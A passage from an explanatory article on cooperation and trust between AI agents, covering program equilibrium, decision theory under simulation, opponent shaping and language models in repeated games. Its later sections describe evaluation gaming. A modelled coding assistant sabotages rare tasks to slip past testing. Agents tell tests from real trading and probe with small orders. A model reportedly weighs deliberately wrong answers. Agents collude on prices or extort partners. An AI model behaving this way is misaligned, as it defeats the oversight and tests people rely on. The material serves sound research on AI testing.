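Let S be the statement that both programs cooperate. If a proof of S exists, each program will find that the other cooperates, so both will cooperate and S will be true. The proof system can therefore prove, just from the code, that if S is provable, then S is true. A consistent proof system of this kind cannot prove the same if-then claim for every statement. According to Löb's theorem, it can do so only for statements that it can also prove. This means it can prove S, so both programs find the proof and cooperate.

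The original argument puts no limit on the length of a proof, but a real program has to stop searching at some point. Andrew Critch showed in 2019 that a version of Löb's theorem still holds when programs consider only proofs up to a certain length. Two such programs cooperate if their limits are high enough, even if the limits differ. The programs can also differ in the spacing of their code, their programming language and, within some bounds, their proof system.

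It matters that FairBot looks for proof of cooperation. The reverse program defects if it can prove that the other will defect, and otherwise cooperates. Two copies of it defect against each other, by the same reasoning as before. How it plays against FairBot was an open problem until *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) solved it for one proof system. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere turns each program into the other, and turns any proof that one is looking for into an equally long proof that the other is looking for, so either both searches succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, FairBot would cooperate with a defector, which it never does. Both searches therefore fail, so FairBot defects and the other program cooperates.

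FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates unconditionally, although it would get 4 instead of 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that the other program would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself, but defects against unconditional cooperators.

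All these programs are tiny. Duclaux and colleagues had a computer check their results for about a dozen programs, most only a few lines long, and the proofs and their groundwork came to about 159,000 lines. Language-model agents wrote most of that in about two months, so proofs are getting easier to produce. But nobody knows how to prove comparable facts about a large neural network, whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers instead of readable rules.

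### Simulating the other program

A program can also find out what another will do by running it. The obvious design runs the other program and copies its move, but if both players submit such a program, each keeps starting the other and neither finishes. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) solves this with a program often called the grounded bot. With a small probability e, it cooperates without looking at the other program. Otherwise it simulates the other program playing against it and copies that program's move.

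When two grounded bots meet, the first may simulate the second, which may simulate the first, and so on. Each step has a chance e of ending the chain, so the chain eventually ends with probability 1. With e at 1%, fewer than one chain in a hundred reaches 500 simulations. The last program in the chain cooperates, and each earlier program copies the move of the one it simulated, so two grounded bots always cooperate.

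Suppose one player submits the grounded bot and the other submits a program that always defects. The grounded bot cooperates with probability e and otherwise copies the defection, so the defector's expected payoff is 4e + 1(1 − e), or 1 + 3e. Cooperating would give the defector 3, so defecting is worse whenever e is below 2/3.

Defecting only some of the time doesn't help either. If a program cooperates with probability p, the grounded bot cooperates with probability e + (1 − e)p, and the program's player receives 1 + 3e + p(2 − 3e) on average. This rises with p as long as e is below 2/3, so always cooperating is best. This limit on e depends on the payoffs. For the two charitable funds it is 1/2, because a fund that always gives to its own town receives 30,000 + 20,000e units on average, compared with 40,000 for cooperating.

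A small e protects the grounded bot better but requires more computation, as the table shows for the payoffs of the postal swap.

| e | Payoff to a program that always defects | Grounded bot's payoff against it | Average simulations when two grounded bots meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.03 | 0.99 | 99 |
| 10% | 1.30 | 0.90 | 9 |
| 50% | 2.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 70% | 3.10 | 0.30 | 0.4 |

Unlike FairBot, the grounded bot can cooperate while its opponent defects, but this rarely happens when e is small. It behaves much like tit for tat, with the earlier rounds taking place inside the simulation. Oesterheld suggests that it could avoid most of the computation by recognising another grounded bot and working out the result directly.

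The grounded bot also cooperates with proof-based programs, at least in a simple case that Oesterheld describes in the interview. Suppose a program cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, the other program will cooperate". A grounded bot either cooperates at once or copies its opponent, so the statement is easy to prove. The proof-based program then cooperates, and so does the grounded bot. Two teams could therefore write programs with different designs that still cooperate, which is impossible with copy-checking.

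### Three or more players

The grounded bot does not work well with more than two players. With three, each bot would need to simulate two others, and each of those simulations would start two more. If e is 1%, every simulation starts 1.98 new ones on average, so they multiply faster than they end. Simulating one opponent at random would avoid this, but if that opponent defected, the bot might be unable to tell whether it was cheating or punishing the third player.

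Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, solved this by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers. Each program stops if the first number is below e. Otherwise it simulates every program, including itself, on the same list with numbers removed from the front, so every branch ends no later than the first number below e. The programs can also look back over several simulated rounds, which lets them use almost any strategy from repeated games. Cooper and colleagues proved that such programs can sustain the same wide range of payoffs that the folk theorem allows patient players in repeated games.

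They proved that simulation cannot achieve all of this without shared random numbers. Suppose Alice's program uses private random numbers to defect with a small probability. Two other programs simulate hers with different numbers, so one simulation may show it defecting while the other shows it cooperating. If stopping Alice requires both programs to punish her together, she can sometimes defect without facing that joint punishment.

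Using shared random numbers requires everyone to agree on where the numbers come from and how to use them. The programs also have to punish anyone who uses private random numbers, even for something harmless. This brings back some of the advance coordination that simulation was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Is the published code the code that runs?

All of these designs assume that the code a program reads is the code the other agent will run. But a fund could publish a cooperative program and run a different one. Barasz and colleagues called the perfectly reliable exchange of code one of the most artificial features of their setup.

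Suppose each player can replace its program with one that acts differently, without changing anything the other player's program sees. Duclaux and colleagues proved that the program game then has the same outcomes in pure equilibria (those in which nobody randomises between programs) as the original game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that means mutual defection. Even one such player is enough to prevent cooperation there, because that player will defect and the other will not want to be the only cooperator.

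Testing an agent from outside may not reveal whether it will cooperate, because an agent that can tell a test from a real deal can behave well in the test and then defect. Simulating the agent has the same weakness unless the simulated program receives exactly the same inputs as the real one. For a language-model agent, those inputs include messages, web pages and records of earlier work, and the simulation would have to reproduce all of them convincingly.

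Simulation does work with neural networks, since running a network doesn't require understanding it. But the other side needs the network itself, which many AI companies keep secret. If the owner only answers queries about what its agent would do, the other side has to trust the answers. Smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain, fit the theory better because anyone can usually inspect the code that will execute. But they are much simpler than most AI agents.

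Agents may be able to cooperate without seeing each other's full code. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) studies players that learn only how similar their programs are. Duclaux and colleagues gave each program a signal about which of eight programs it was facing, and varied how informative the signal was. In one setting, a program cooperated only if it put at least 80% probability on opponents with which it would cooperate. When the signal removed 47% of the uncertainty about the opponent, every equilibrium was mutual defection. At 48%, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every population reached it in simulations where successful programs spread. When programs required only 50% probability, the signal needed to remove 14% of the uncertainty for a cooperative equilibrium to appear.

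The jump is probably partly due to the setup, which used eight programs and a fixed cut-off. Some of the results also assume an answer to an unsolved problem about how long certain proofs must be. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still led to full cooperation, but there was no single threshold. The safer conclusion is that partial information can be enough for cooperation if it is hard to fake.

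### Programs that people and language models write

People have not done well at writing programs for this game. Glass (2026) reports in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* that in an open tournament in 2013, attempts to analyse opponents' code failed so badly that the top three places went to programs that ignored it and played at random. In a later contest that Filan took part in, many programs searched the opponent's code for a phrase that promised cooperation, even though a program can contain such a phrase and still defect.

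Language models are better at reading code. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models 239 programs written by people for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked them to predict whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. OpenAI's o4-mini, the best model tested, was right 88% of the time when the researchers hid the programs' names, and 84% when they also scrambled the names of variables and functions. Newer models would probably do better. But it is easier to predict a program's moves against an opponent that always cooperates than against one that is reading the program and reacting to it.

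Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents based on the Kimi K2 model write programs to play against each other. In each of ten stages, each agent saw its opponent's previous program and wrote a new one, which could read the opponent's new code as it played. The researchers told some agents to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to deceive where it helped. The programs used their opponent's code most in the first stage and much less after that. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents moved towards simple variants of tit for tat, which need only a record of past moves.

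The experiment is weak evidence for program equilibrium because each program played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma and the agents met again in the next stage, so ordinary repetition could explain much of the cooperation. In a simulation where successful types spread, either the cooperative or the deceptive type could take over in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In a second game, where players collected coins on a grid, the plain payoff maximisers took over from every starting point. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also cite an earlier experiment in which reinforcement-learning agents that could see each other's workings failed to reach cooperative equilibria.

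Glass used strategies written in plain language instead of code. One player, the dictator, either splits a pot of 60 equally or takes it all, and its strategy can depend on the text of the other player's strategy. The players then swap roles. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 read both texts and decided which choice the dictator's strategy implied. Paraphrasing a strategy would defeat a check for exact copies, but it need not change such a judge's decision.

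The strategy "share if and only if the other would share with me" scored highest of the nine, with a total of 59.1. Always sharing scored 48.1 and always taking scored 40.4. Two other models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, agreed with the original judge on 97.5% and 96.3% of the 81 decisions.

When two copies of the winning strategy meet, however, the text is consistent with either both sharing or both taking everything. The judge chose sharing, so the cooperation came partly from the model and not from the strategies. Glass's scoring also penalized sharing only lightly, since being shared with once made up for sharing about five times. The judge carried out every strategy faithfully, so nobody could publish one strategy and follow another. Two companies that wanted to use this method would need a judge they both trusted, much like the mediator in the postal swap.

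### When openness helps the wrong side

An agent that reveals its code may also reveal its weaknesses. If the agent selling the folding bike in Anthropic's office market had read the buyer's instructions, it could have held out for the most the buyer would pay. Oesterheld notes that trading firms keep their programs secret for a similar reason, since one trader's gain is usually another's loss. Sharing code suits the charitable funds better because their main difficulty is trust, not bargaining over a price.

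An agent can keep some information private by revealing only the part of its code that commits it to a promise. For example, an agent buying a bike could prove that it will pay on delivery without showing its top price. But this helps the other side only if the hidden code cannot override the promise.

Competing sellers can also use these programs to keep prices high. Each seller's copy-checking program would charge the high price if the rival's program is identical to its own, and undercut the rival otherwise. This would work even for sellers that compete only once, such as two bidders for a single contract, who can't deter each other by threatening a later price war.

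Competition authorities can read public code too. A line of code that makes a high price depend on a rival's program would be much clearer evidence of collusion than a history of prices. To avoid detection, sellers might share their code only with each other, or rely on knowing that they all use the same model.

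## How should an agent act if it may be a copy or a simulation?

The copy-checking program cooperates with a copy because its author chose that rule beforehand. Suppose instead that an agent in the postal swap has to decide for itself, knowing only that the other side runs an exact copy of it. This could easily happen, since two people can use the same software agent. Both copies receive the same information, so they will almost certainly make the same choice. Each gets 3 if both send their items and 1 if both keep them, which is a reason to send. But whatever the copy does, the agent gets 1 more by keeping its item than by sending it.

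### Evidential and causal reasoning

Suppose two agents play a prisoner's dilemma in which each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and a lone cooperator gets 0. An agent following evidential decision theory chooses the act that would be the best news about the outcome. If the other agent will make the same choice with probability s, cooperating is worth 3s and defecting is worth s + 4(1 − s), so the agent cooperates when s is above 2/3. An agent following causal decision theory chooses the act with the best effects. It treats the probability p that the other agent will cooperate as something it cannot influence, so cooperating is worth 3p and defecting is worth 1 + 3p. It therefore defects even against a perfect copy. Standard game theory gives the same answer because it also holds the other player's choice fixed.

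Philosophers have argued about this since 1969, when Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem. An agent can take an opaque box alone, or take it along with a transparent box that holds $1,000. A predictor has already put $1 million in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and left it empty otherwise. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, an agent that takes only the opaque box can expect $900,000 and an agent that takes both can expect $101,000, so an evidential reasoner takes only the opaque box. A causal reasoner takes both, because its choice cannot change what is in the opaque box and the transparent box adds $1,000 either way.

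Causal and evidential decision theory both have problems in some cases. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, cite thought experiments by the philosopher Arif Ahmed in which causal reasoners make choices that are inconsistent over time. Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, describes bets that an evidential reasoner would accept one by one, although together they guarantee a loss. His argument assumes that a choice in one situation is evidence about choices in a different but symmetric one. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) rejects both theories on the grounds that neither captures the causal structure of Newcomb's problem.

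The question is sometimes easier for an agent's designer than for the agent. If one person writes the code that both copies run, that code causes both choices, so even a causal reasoner would write an agent that cooperates with its copies. But this works only while nobody can change one copy alone. If each principal can tell its own copy to defect, the principals face an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma.

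### What learning agents do

Most AI agents do not follow an explicit decision theory, so researchers have asked which theory different kinds of training lead to. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, studied learners that estimate the value of each action, as Q-learning does. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows how often the learner takes each option. A learner that always takes one box gets 10, and one that always takes both gets 5. But whatever the learner's current habits, taking both boxes on a given occasion brings 5 more on average. Its value estimates come to reflect this, so it takes both boxes more often and ends up with 5.

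Bell and colleagues proved that if such a learner keeps exploring and settles on a policy, every action it still takes must be the best one given that policy. When its opponent follows the same policy, the outcome is a Nash equilibrium. Two copies that learn this way can therefore settle only on defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A learner that stops exploring early could get stuck on taking one box, much as the Q-learning sellers got stuck on high prices.

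Learners that assign values to whole policies tend to behave evidentially, according to earlier work that Bell and colleagues cite. In their example, a self-driving car drives carefully on some days and aggressively on others. If other drivers cannot tell which day it is, careful driving may look better. But once people know that a whole fleet is careful, they start cutting those cars off. A company would discover this by comparing fleets that always drive one way, but not by comparing a car's careful days with its aggressive ones.

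An agent's choice can also depend on how an overseer scores it. Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, analysed an agent that tries to get the highest score from an overseer. The agent's own decision theory determines its choice if the overseer sees how much money it made and scores that, but the overseer's theory determines it if the overseer sees only the choice and has to estimate the money. In Newcomb's problem, an overseer who sees only the choice and reasons evidentially would give about 900,000 points for taking one box and 101,000 for taking both. Even an agent that reasons causally then takes one box, because its choice causes the score.

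Meulemans and colleagues studied idealised agents that predict their own actions as well as their observations. Such an agent can learn that similar agents behave similarly. It then treats its own inclination to cooperate as evidence about what its copy will do, which can lead it to cooperate. Language models also predict actions and observations together, so the theory may apply to them. But the proofs require the agent's hypotheses to include the true description of the world, including the agent itself, and the most general version considers every computable universe.

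### Language models that know they are similar

Agents need not be exact copies for this reasoning to apply. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* proves that a single number measuring two agents' similarity can support the same cooperative outcomes as full access to each other's code. It also shows that agents can learn to cooperate this way with simple machine-learning methods.

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* tested nine language models in a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 2 each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection. If only one player defected, the defector got 3 and the cooperator got 0. The prompt stated how similar the other player was, from 0% to 100%. Six models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation between 60% and 80%. These thresholds are roughly what evidential reasoning implies. If the similarity score is the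 chance that the other player makes the same choice, cooperating has the higher expected payoff above 75%. If the other player simply defects whenever it is not mirroring the agent, as the models most often assumed, cooperating has the higher expected payoff above 50%.

Of the other three models, GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level, often on causal grounds. GPT-4o chose more or less at random, and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80% but never at 100%. The paper also cites Anthropic's finding, from its evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7, that more capable models tended to view evidential decision theory more favourably.

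More worryingly, most models responded to the score regardless of where it came from. When the prompt said that the score compared random coin tosses or die rolls, only DeepSeek's and Google's Gemma models treated it as noise, and even they sometimes cooperated when the score was 100%. Another agent could exploit such models by inventing a high score. Real scores also depend on what the researchers compare. The models achieved about 72% of the possible gain from cooperation when the scores were based on answers to personality or moral questions, but almost all of them defected when the scores were based on answers to very hard exam questions, on which they differed much more.

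The same reasoning could lead competing sellers that use one model to keep prices high. It also works only when the agents should all do the same thing, whereas the agents built on one model that crowded the same road needed to take different roads.

### Trading agents that may be in a test

A copy may also be a simulation that someone runs to see what the agent will do. Conitzer and Oesterheld imagine a trading strategy that profits the agent using it but harms the market. A regulator bans the strategy but cannot easily detect it in real trading, so it puts copies of trading agents in a simulated exchange, where it can see what they do, and imposes a real fine for misconduct. An agent that cannot tell the simulated exchange from the real one has to consider that its next trade may be a test.

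Suppose the banned strategy earns 100 in the real exchange and nothing in the simulated one. The regulator tosses a fair coin. On tails, it first runs one simulated test and fines the owner 250 if the copy cheats. The agent then trades in the real exchange whichever way the coin landed. Judged in advance, a policy of cheating earns 100 for certain and costs 250 half the time. It loses 25 on average, so the agent should refrain.

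The agent decides during one of these runs, with no memory of any earlier one. It may be trading for real after heads, taking the test after tails, or trading for real after tails. Three agents might reason as follows.

- The first gives each situation a probability of 1/3 and reasons causally, so it considers only the effects of its present choice. Cheating is worth 2/3 × 100 − 1/3 × 250, or about −17, and it refrains.
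- The second thinks that being asked to trade tells it nothing about the coin. It keeps heads at 1/2 and gives each of the other two situations 1/4. It also reasons causally, so cheating is worth 3/4 × 100 − 1/4 × 250, or 12.5, and it cheats.
- The third has the same beliefs as the second but reasons evidentially. If it cheats now, it can expect to have cheated or to cheat in the other run too, because both copies have the same information. Cheating is therefore worth 100 − 1/2 × 250, or −25, and it refrains.

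### Sleeping Beauty

The disagreement between the first two agents is a puzzle about self-locating beliefs, which are beliefs about where, when or which copy one is. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, which the philosopher Adam Elga presented in 2000, researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and a drug makes her forget each waking. The problem is to decide what probability she should give to heads when she wakes.

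Halfers answer 1/2, because the coin is fair and Beauty always knew she would wake at least once. Thirders answer 1/3, because if the researchers repeated the experiment many times, only a third of her wakings would follow heads. Conitzer and Oesterheld give a version without copies, in which a car's AI takes over when the driver falls asleep and keeps no record of it. Half of all drivers are good and cause one such emergency, and the rest are bad and cause two. Each time the AI takes over, it faces the same problem as Beauty in judging how likely its driver is to be good.

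In the trading example, the same belief can lead to a good or a bad decision, depending on the agent's decision theory. The table adds the remaining combination and shows how large the fine must be to deter each agent.

| How the agent judges cheating | Expected gain with a fine of 250 | Cheats unless the fine exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| In advance | −25 | 200 |
| Thirder, causal | −16.7 | 200 |
| Halfer, evidential | −25 | 200 |
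| Halfer, causal | 12.5 | 300 |
| Thirder, evidential | −66.7 | 150 |

The causal thirder and the evidential halfer always agree with the judgment made in advance about whether to cheat. The causal halfer gives the test too little weight. The evidential thirder counts the second run twice, once by treating tails as more likely and again by assuming that its choice determines what happens in both runs. With a fine of 175, it would refuse to cheat even though cheating would gain 12.5 on average. This mistake would help the regulator here, but it could also make an agent turn down a legitimate trade.

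Many AI agents would not have to settle the philosophical question. If an agent scored each action by its average reward and learned from all its runs, its data would include two real trades for every test. Its estimate of the reward for cheating would then approach −16.7, the causal thirder's answer. A regulator can also avoid the question by setting the fine above 300, which deters all four agents.

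Conitzer (2015) proved in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* that a causal thirder always maximises its expected payoff, judged in advance, when each choice adds a separate amount to the total. A causal halfer sometimes does not. Abramowitz (2025) similarly found in *Sleeping Kelly* that a thirder using a betting strategy that is optimal in the long run can avoid sets of bets that guarantee a loss, but a halfer using the same strategy cannot.

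Conitzer warns against concluding that thirders are right, using a game that involves no coin. Beauty wakes three times and presses Left or Right each time, without remembering the other wakings. She gets $200 if she never presses Right, $300 if she presses it once, nothing if she presses it twice and $100 if she presses it three times. Suppose she reasons causally and assumes that she makes the same choice on the other two days. Pressing Right today then raises her payoff from $200 to $300 if that choice is Left, and from nothing to $100 if it is Right. So she presses Right every time and gets $100, although pressing Left every time would have paid $200. Her beliefs about which day it is are beyond dispute, so a poor payoff doesn't show that an agent's beliefs are wrong.

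Beauty has to coordinate with herself here, much as separate players have to settle on one of several equilibria. If she can randomise, her best plan in advance is to press Right about 15% of the time, which earns her about $221 on average. If she expects to follow this plan on the other days, she has no reason to depart from it today, but the same is true of always pressing Right. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, explain that the best plan in advance is always an equilibrium for both well-matched pairs of beliefs and decision theory, the causal thirder and the evidential halfer, when both use suitably general versions of these rules. But finding that plan can be computationally very hard, so an agent with a well-matched pair may still settle on a worse one.

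### Simulating a partner before trusting it

Simulation can also help agents that want to cooperate. In the trust game, the first player can give the second $10, which triples on the way, and the second can then return some of the $30. A selfish second player would return nothing, so the first gives nothing. But if the first player can simulate the second, a second player holding $30 may be in a simulation, where returning $15 would persuade the first player to hand over real money. How likely this is depends on how often the first player simulates, which depends on how trustworthy the first player expects the second to be.

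*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) works out the equilibria of a similar game. Alice can let a company's AI manage her savings of $100,000. If the AI cooperates, she and the company each gain $25,000. If it defects, the company takes all $150,000. For $7,000, Alice can simulate the AI first and learn exactly what it will do. If the company always cooperated, Alice would be tempted to save the fee, and the company would then be tempted to cheat her, so it is not an equilibrium for Alice always to check and the company always to cooperate.

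In the cooperative equilibrium, Alice simulates the AI 5/6 of the time and otherwise trusts it blindly, while the company makes it defect 7% of the time. The company gets $25,000 if it cooperates and the same on average if it defects, because defecting gives it a 1/6 chance of $150,000. Alice averages $16,250 whether she simulates or not. Both do better than they would without simulation, when Alice keeps her money in the bank. If the fee dropped to $1,000, Alice would still simulate 5/6 of the time, but the AI would defect only 1% of the time. The old equilibrium, in which Alice expects the company to cheat and walks away, still exists.

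Kovařík and colleagues proved that, under a mild technical condition, simulation creates an equilibrium that is better for both players if it uses few enough resources and the only obstacle to cooperation is lack of trust in the simulated player. Simulation can hurt both players when cooperation depends on secrecy. For example, suppose two players could start a business together, and one would protect its share of the profits with a password. If the other could simulate it, learn the password and steal the money, the first would refuse to start the business.

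These results assume that the simulation predicts even the AI's random choices. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) considers what happens if the simulation reveals only the probabilities. In the paper's trust game, Alice gains $20,000 if a robot cooperates and loses $100,000 if it defects. Once she has paid for the simulation, she will trust the robot if it cooperates even slightly more than 5/6 of the time, so its owner has no reason to make it more reliable than that. Alice then gains almost nothing from trusting it and cannot recover the cost of the simulation, so she doesn't simulate, and cooperation breaks down.

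Giving Alice a cautious option can restore it. Suppose she can also trust the robot partially, gaining $10,000 if it cooperates and losing $25,000 if it defects. She now prefers full trust only if the robot cooperates at least 88% of the time. Full trust earns the owner much more, which gives the owner a reason to meet that standard, and Alice gains enough to cover a $2,000 simulation. Unpredictable randomness can even be useful when privacy matters, because a partner that learns only that a password is random cannot use that knowledge to steal anything.

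### Telling a test from the real market

Fining simulated misconduct deters an agent only if it cannot recognise the simulation. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen et al., 2025) compares the problem to the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars detected emissions tests and temporarily polluted less. In the paper's model, a company runs a coding assistant on 1,000 tests and, if it finds no sabotage, uses the assistant on 10,000 real tasks. An assistant that wants to sabotage code but cannot recognise tests does best by sabotaging about one task in 1,000. It then has a 37% chance of passing, and if it passes, it sabotages about ten real tasks. An assistant that recognises every test can pass them all and then sabotage every real task.

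Agents could undermine the trading regulator by recognising only some of its tests. With a fine of 250, an agent that recognised more than one test in five, and cheated whenever it did not recognise one, would make money on average. If it recognised nine tests in ten, the fine would have to exceed 2,000 to make cheating unprofitable. Language models have already recognised some tests. Kovařík and colleagues describe an early case in which Anthropic's Claude 3.7 considered giving wrong answers on purpose, then reasoned that it seemed to be facing a test of its ethics and answered correctly.

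Clues in the real exchange are harder to counter, as the model of Kovařík and colleagues shows. An agent might notice that prices are reacting to news that no simulation could have contained. If it cheats only when it is certain that the exchange is real, it passes every test, and neither more tests nor a larger fine will deter it. The regulator would have to put the same clues in its simulations, perhaps by feeding them live prices and news. But a live feed would not show how other traders react to the agent's own orders, so an agent could place a small order to check whether the exchange is real.

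## Do AI agents reach the equilibria that game theory describes?

Repetition, contracts and readable code can each make cooperation an equilibrium, but mutual defection usually remains one too. Agents will cooperate only if they settle on the same equilibrium and respond to payoffs roughly as game theorists assume, and there are reasons to doubt that they will do either.

### Two meeting places

Two agents have to choose where their principals will meet, and they cannot communicate. One principal prefers the station and the other the library, but both would rather meet than not.

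| | Station | Library |
|---|---|---|
| **Station** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Library** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Game theorists call this game the Battle of the Sexes. Meeting at the station and meeting at the library are both equilibria. But if each agent plays its part in the equilibrium it prefers, they go to different places and both get 0. The same happens if each goes to the place the other prefers.

In a third equilibrium, each agent goes to its own favourite place with probability 3/5. The row agent then averages 1.2 at either place (3 × 2/5 at the station, 2 × 3/5 at the library), so it has no reason to change, and the same is true of the column agent. They meet only 48% of the time, and each averages less than the 2 or 3 it would get if they agreed on a place. More intelligence would not help much, because an agent can list all three equilibria and still not know which one the other agent will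 play.

Repeated games make this problem worse because they have so many equilibria. In the unequal equilibrium of the repeated postal swap, one agent always sends its item and the other sends only every other round. If each agent expects to be the one that sends every other round, both send in the first round and keep their items in the second. Each treats the other's failure to send as a breach and defects from then on, so both end up with 1 per round. Conitzer and Oesterheld warn that if each player picks an equilibrium that is slightly better for itself, the result may be neither an equilibrium nor a good outcome.

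### Finding an equilibrium and finding a good one

In large games, even computing an equilibrium can be hard. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and choices has at least one equilibrium. Finding one in a two-player game is PPAD-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem in PPAD, a class of problems that always have a solution. Finding the equilibrium with the highest total payoff is NP-hard. An algorithm for that problem has to rule out any better equilibrium, and the number of equilibria can grow exponentially with the size of the game.

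No known method quickly finds an equilibrium in every large game. Finding the best equilibrium is at least as hard, since the best equilibrium is itself an equilibrium and a method that finds just any equilibrium might stop at a bad one. Computing an equilibrium is easier when two players play a game repeatedly, because they can support a simple agreement with the threats of punishment behind the folk theorem.

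AI researchers long had little reason to care which equilibrium a program found, because many of their benchmarks were two-player games such as chess and poker, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. In those games, every equilibrium strategy is as good as any other. Conitzer and Oesterheld argue that developers of agents for wider use have to consider which equilibrium their agents should play. One remedy is a convention, such as meeting at the place that comes first in the alphabet. An agent that prefers another place would still follow the convention, because it gains nothing by going elsewhere alone. However, principals who lose from a convention have reason to oppose it before everyone adopts it.

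### Why ordinary learners drift into defection

Agents can also reach an equilibrium by learning instead of calculating. Conitzer and Oesterheld write that in experiments with repeated games and program games, standard learning algorithms reached mutual defection even though cooperative equilibria existed.

The start of training helps explain why. An untrained partner acts more or less at random, regardless of what the agent does. In the postal swap, an agent whose partner cooperates half the time earns an average of 1.5 per round by cooperating and 2.5 by defecting. Both agents therefore learn to defect before either has learned to reward cooperation. Once both defect, neither gains by changing alone.

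This is only a tendency, since Q-learning sellers did learn to keep prices high. Learners can also settle on strategies that are not a Nash equilibrium, as pricing and trading agents did when they stopped trying actions that would have earned more.

### Learning that accounts for the other's learning

An ordinary learner treats its partner's behaviour as fixed when it looks for ways to improve. In 2018, Jakob Foerster and five co-authors published a method that drops this assumption. Their learner considers how well it will do after its partner takes a learning step, and accounts for its own influence on that step. Researchers call this approach opponent shaping.

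Let V₁ be the first agent's expected payoff, and let θ₁ and θ₂ be the parameters that determine how the first and second agents behave. An ordinary learner changes θ₁ in the direction that raises V₁(θ₁, θ₂). An agent that uses Foerster's method changes θ₁ in the direction that raises V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ is the second agent's next learning step, which depends on θ₁.

To see why this can help, suppose an agent in the repeated swap cooperates with probability a after its partner has cooperated and with probability b after its partner has defected. Over many rounds, a partner that always cooperates averages 3a and one that always defects averages 1 + 3b, so the partner will learn to cooperate if a − b is more than 1/3. An ordinary learner has no reason to create this gap, because defecting every time does better against a partner whose behaviour never changes. A shaper does, because the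 gap changes what its partner learns. Foerster and his co-authors found that two agents trained with their method learned to reciprocate and cooperated in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, while ordinary learners did not.

An agent can use the same reasoning to extort its partner. With a = 1 and b = 0, which is tit for tat, both agents average 3. With a = 0.5 and b = 0.1, the partner still does better by cooperating (1.5 instead of 1.3), but the shaper averages 3.5. If both agents try this, each cooperates in only one round in six and averages about 1.33. As in the example of the two meeting places, each agent is insisting on the outcome it prefers.

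The 2018 method in its basic form requires an agent to know its partner's parameters and how its partner learns, information that agents with different owners would rarely reveal. Later methods let the shaper learn by trial and error how to influence a partner. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) applied this idea to language models by making one of two learning agents a shaper. It tested both exploitation and cooperation and concluded that such agents can influence each other's learning through interaction alone. This is an early result, and the agents were still in training. A shaper has less influence over a partner whose owner has finished training it, although a language model can still adapt within a conversation.

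### How language models play repeated games

Language models learn mainly from text, so they may not try to maximise payoffs. *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, in 1,224 games of ten rounds each, then examined the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Battle of the Sexes more closely.

GPT-4 played the Prisoner's Dilemma against a scripted partner that defected in the first round and cooperated in every later one, and GPT-4 never cooperated with it again. When the prompt explained in advance what the partner would do, GPT-4 defected in all ten rounds, which earned it the most points. It became more forgiving when the prompt mentioned that the other player sometimes makes mistakes. Except for that forgiveness, GPT-4 played roughly as a self-interested player should when both sides know which round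 is the last.

GPT-4 did worse in the Battle of the Sexes. Each player got 10 points for meeting at its own favourite place, 7 for meeting at the other's and nothing if they didn't meet. GPT-4 played with a scripted partner that alternated between the two places, as people often do. GPT-4 chose its own favourite every time, so the two met in half the rounds and GPT-4 averaged 5 points a round. It would have averaged 8.5 if it had alternated in step with its partner.

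When Akata and colleagues asked GPT-4 to predict its partner's next move, it predicted the alternation correctly from the fifth round, so a failure to see the pattern cannot explain why it did not take turns. Selfishness cannot explain it either. GPT-4 began to take turns only when it had to make such a prediction before choosing. In an experiment with 195 people, this extra step also helped GPT-4 and its human partners coordinate more successfully.

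Later models differ widely in the same game. *FAIRGAME* (2025) found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet approached perfect coordination over repeated rounds, while Llama 3.1 405B remained largely uncoordinated. *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025) found that letting agents exchange messages consistently helped in the Prisoner's Dilemma but tended to hurt in the Battle of the Sexes. Game theorists would expect the reverse, because messages should help more when agents want to coordinate than when they can gain by breaking a promise. However, the Battle of the Sexes results came from fewer runs and varied widely with the model and the language of the prompt.

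### Does reasoning make models less cooperative?

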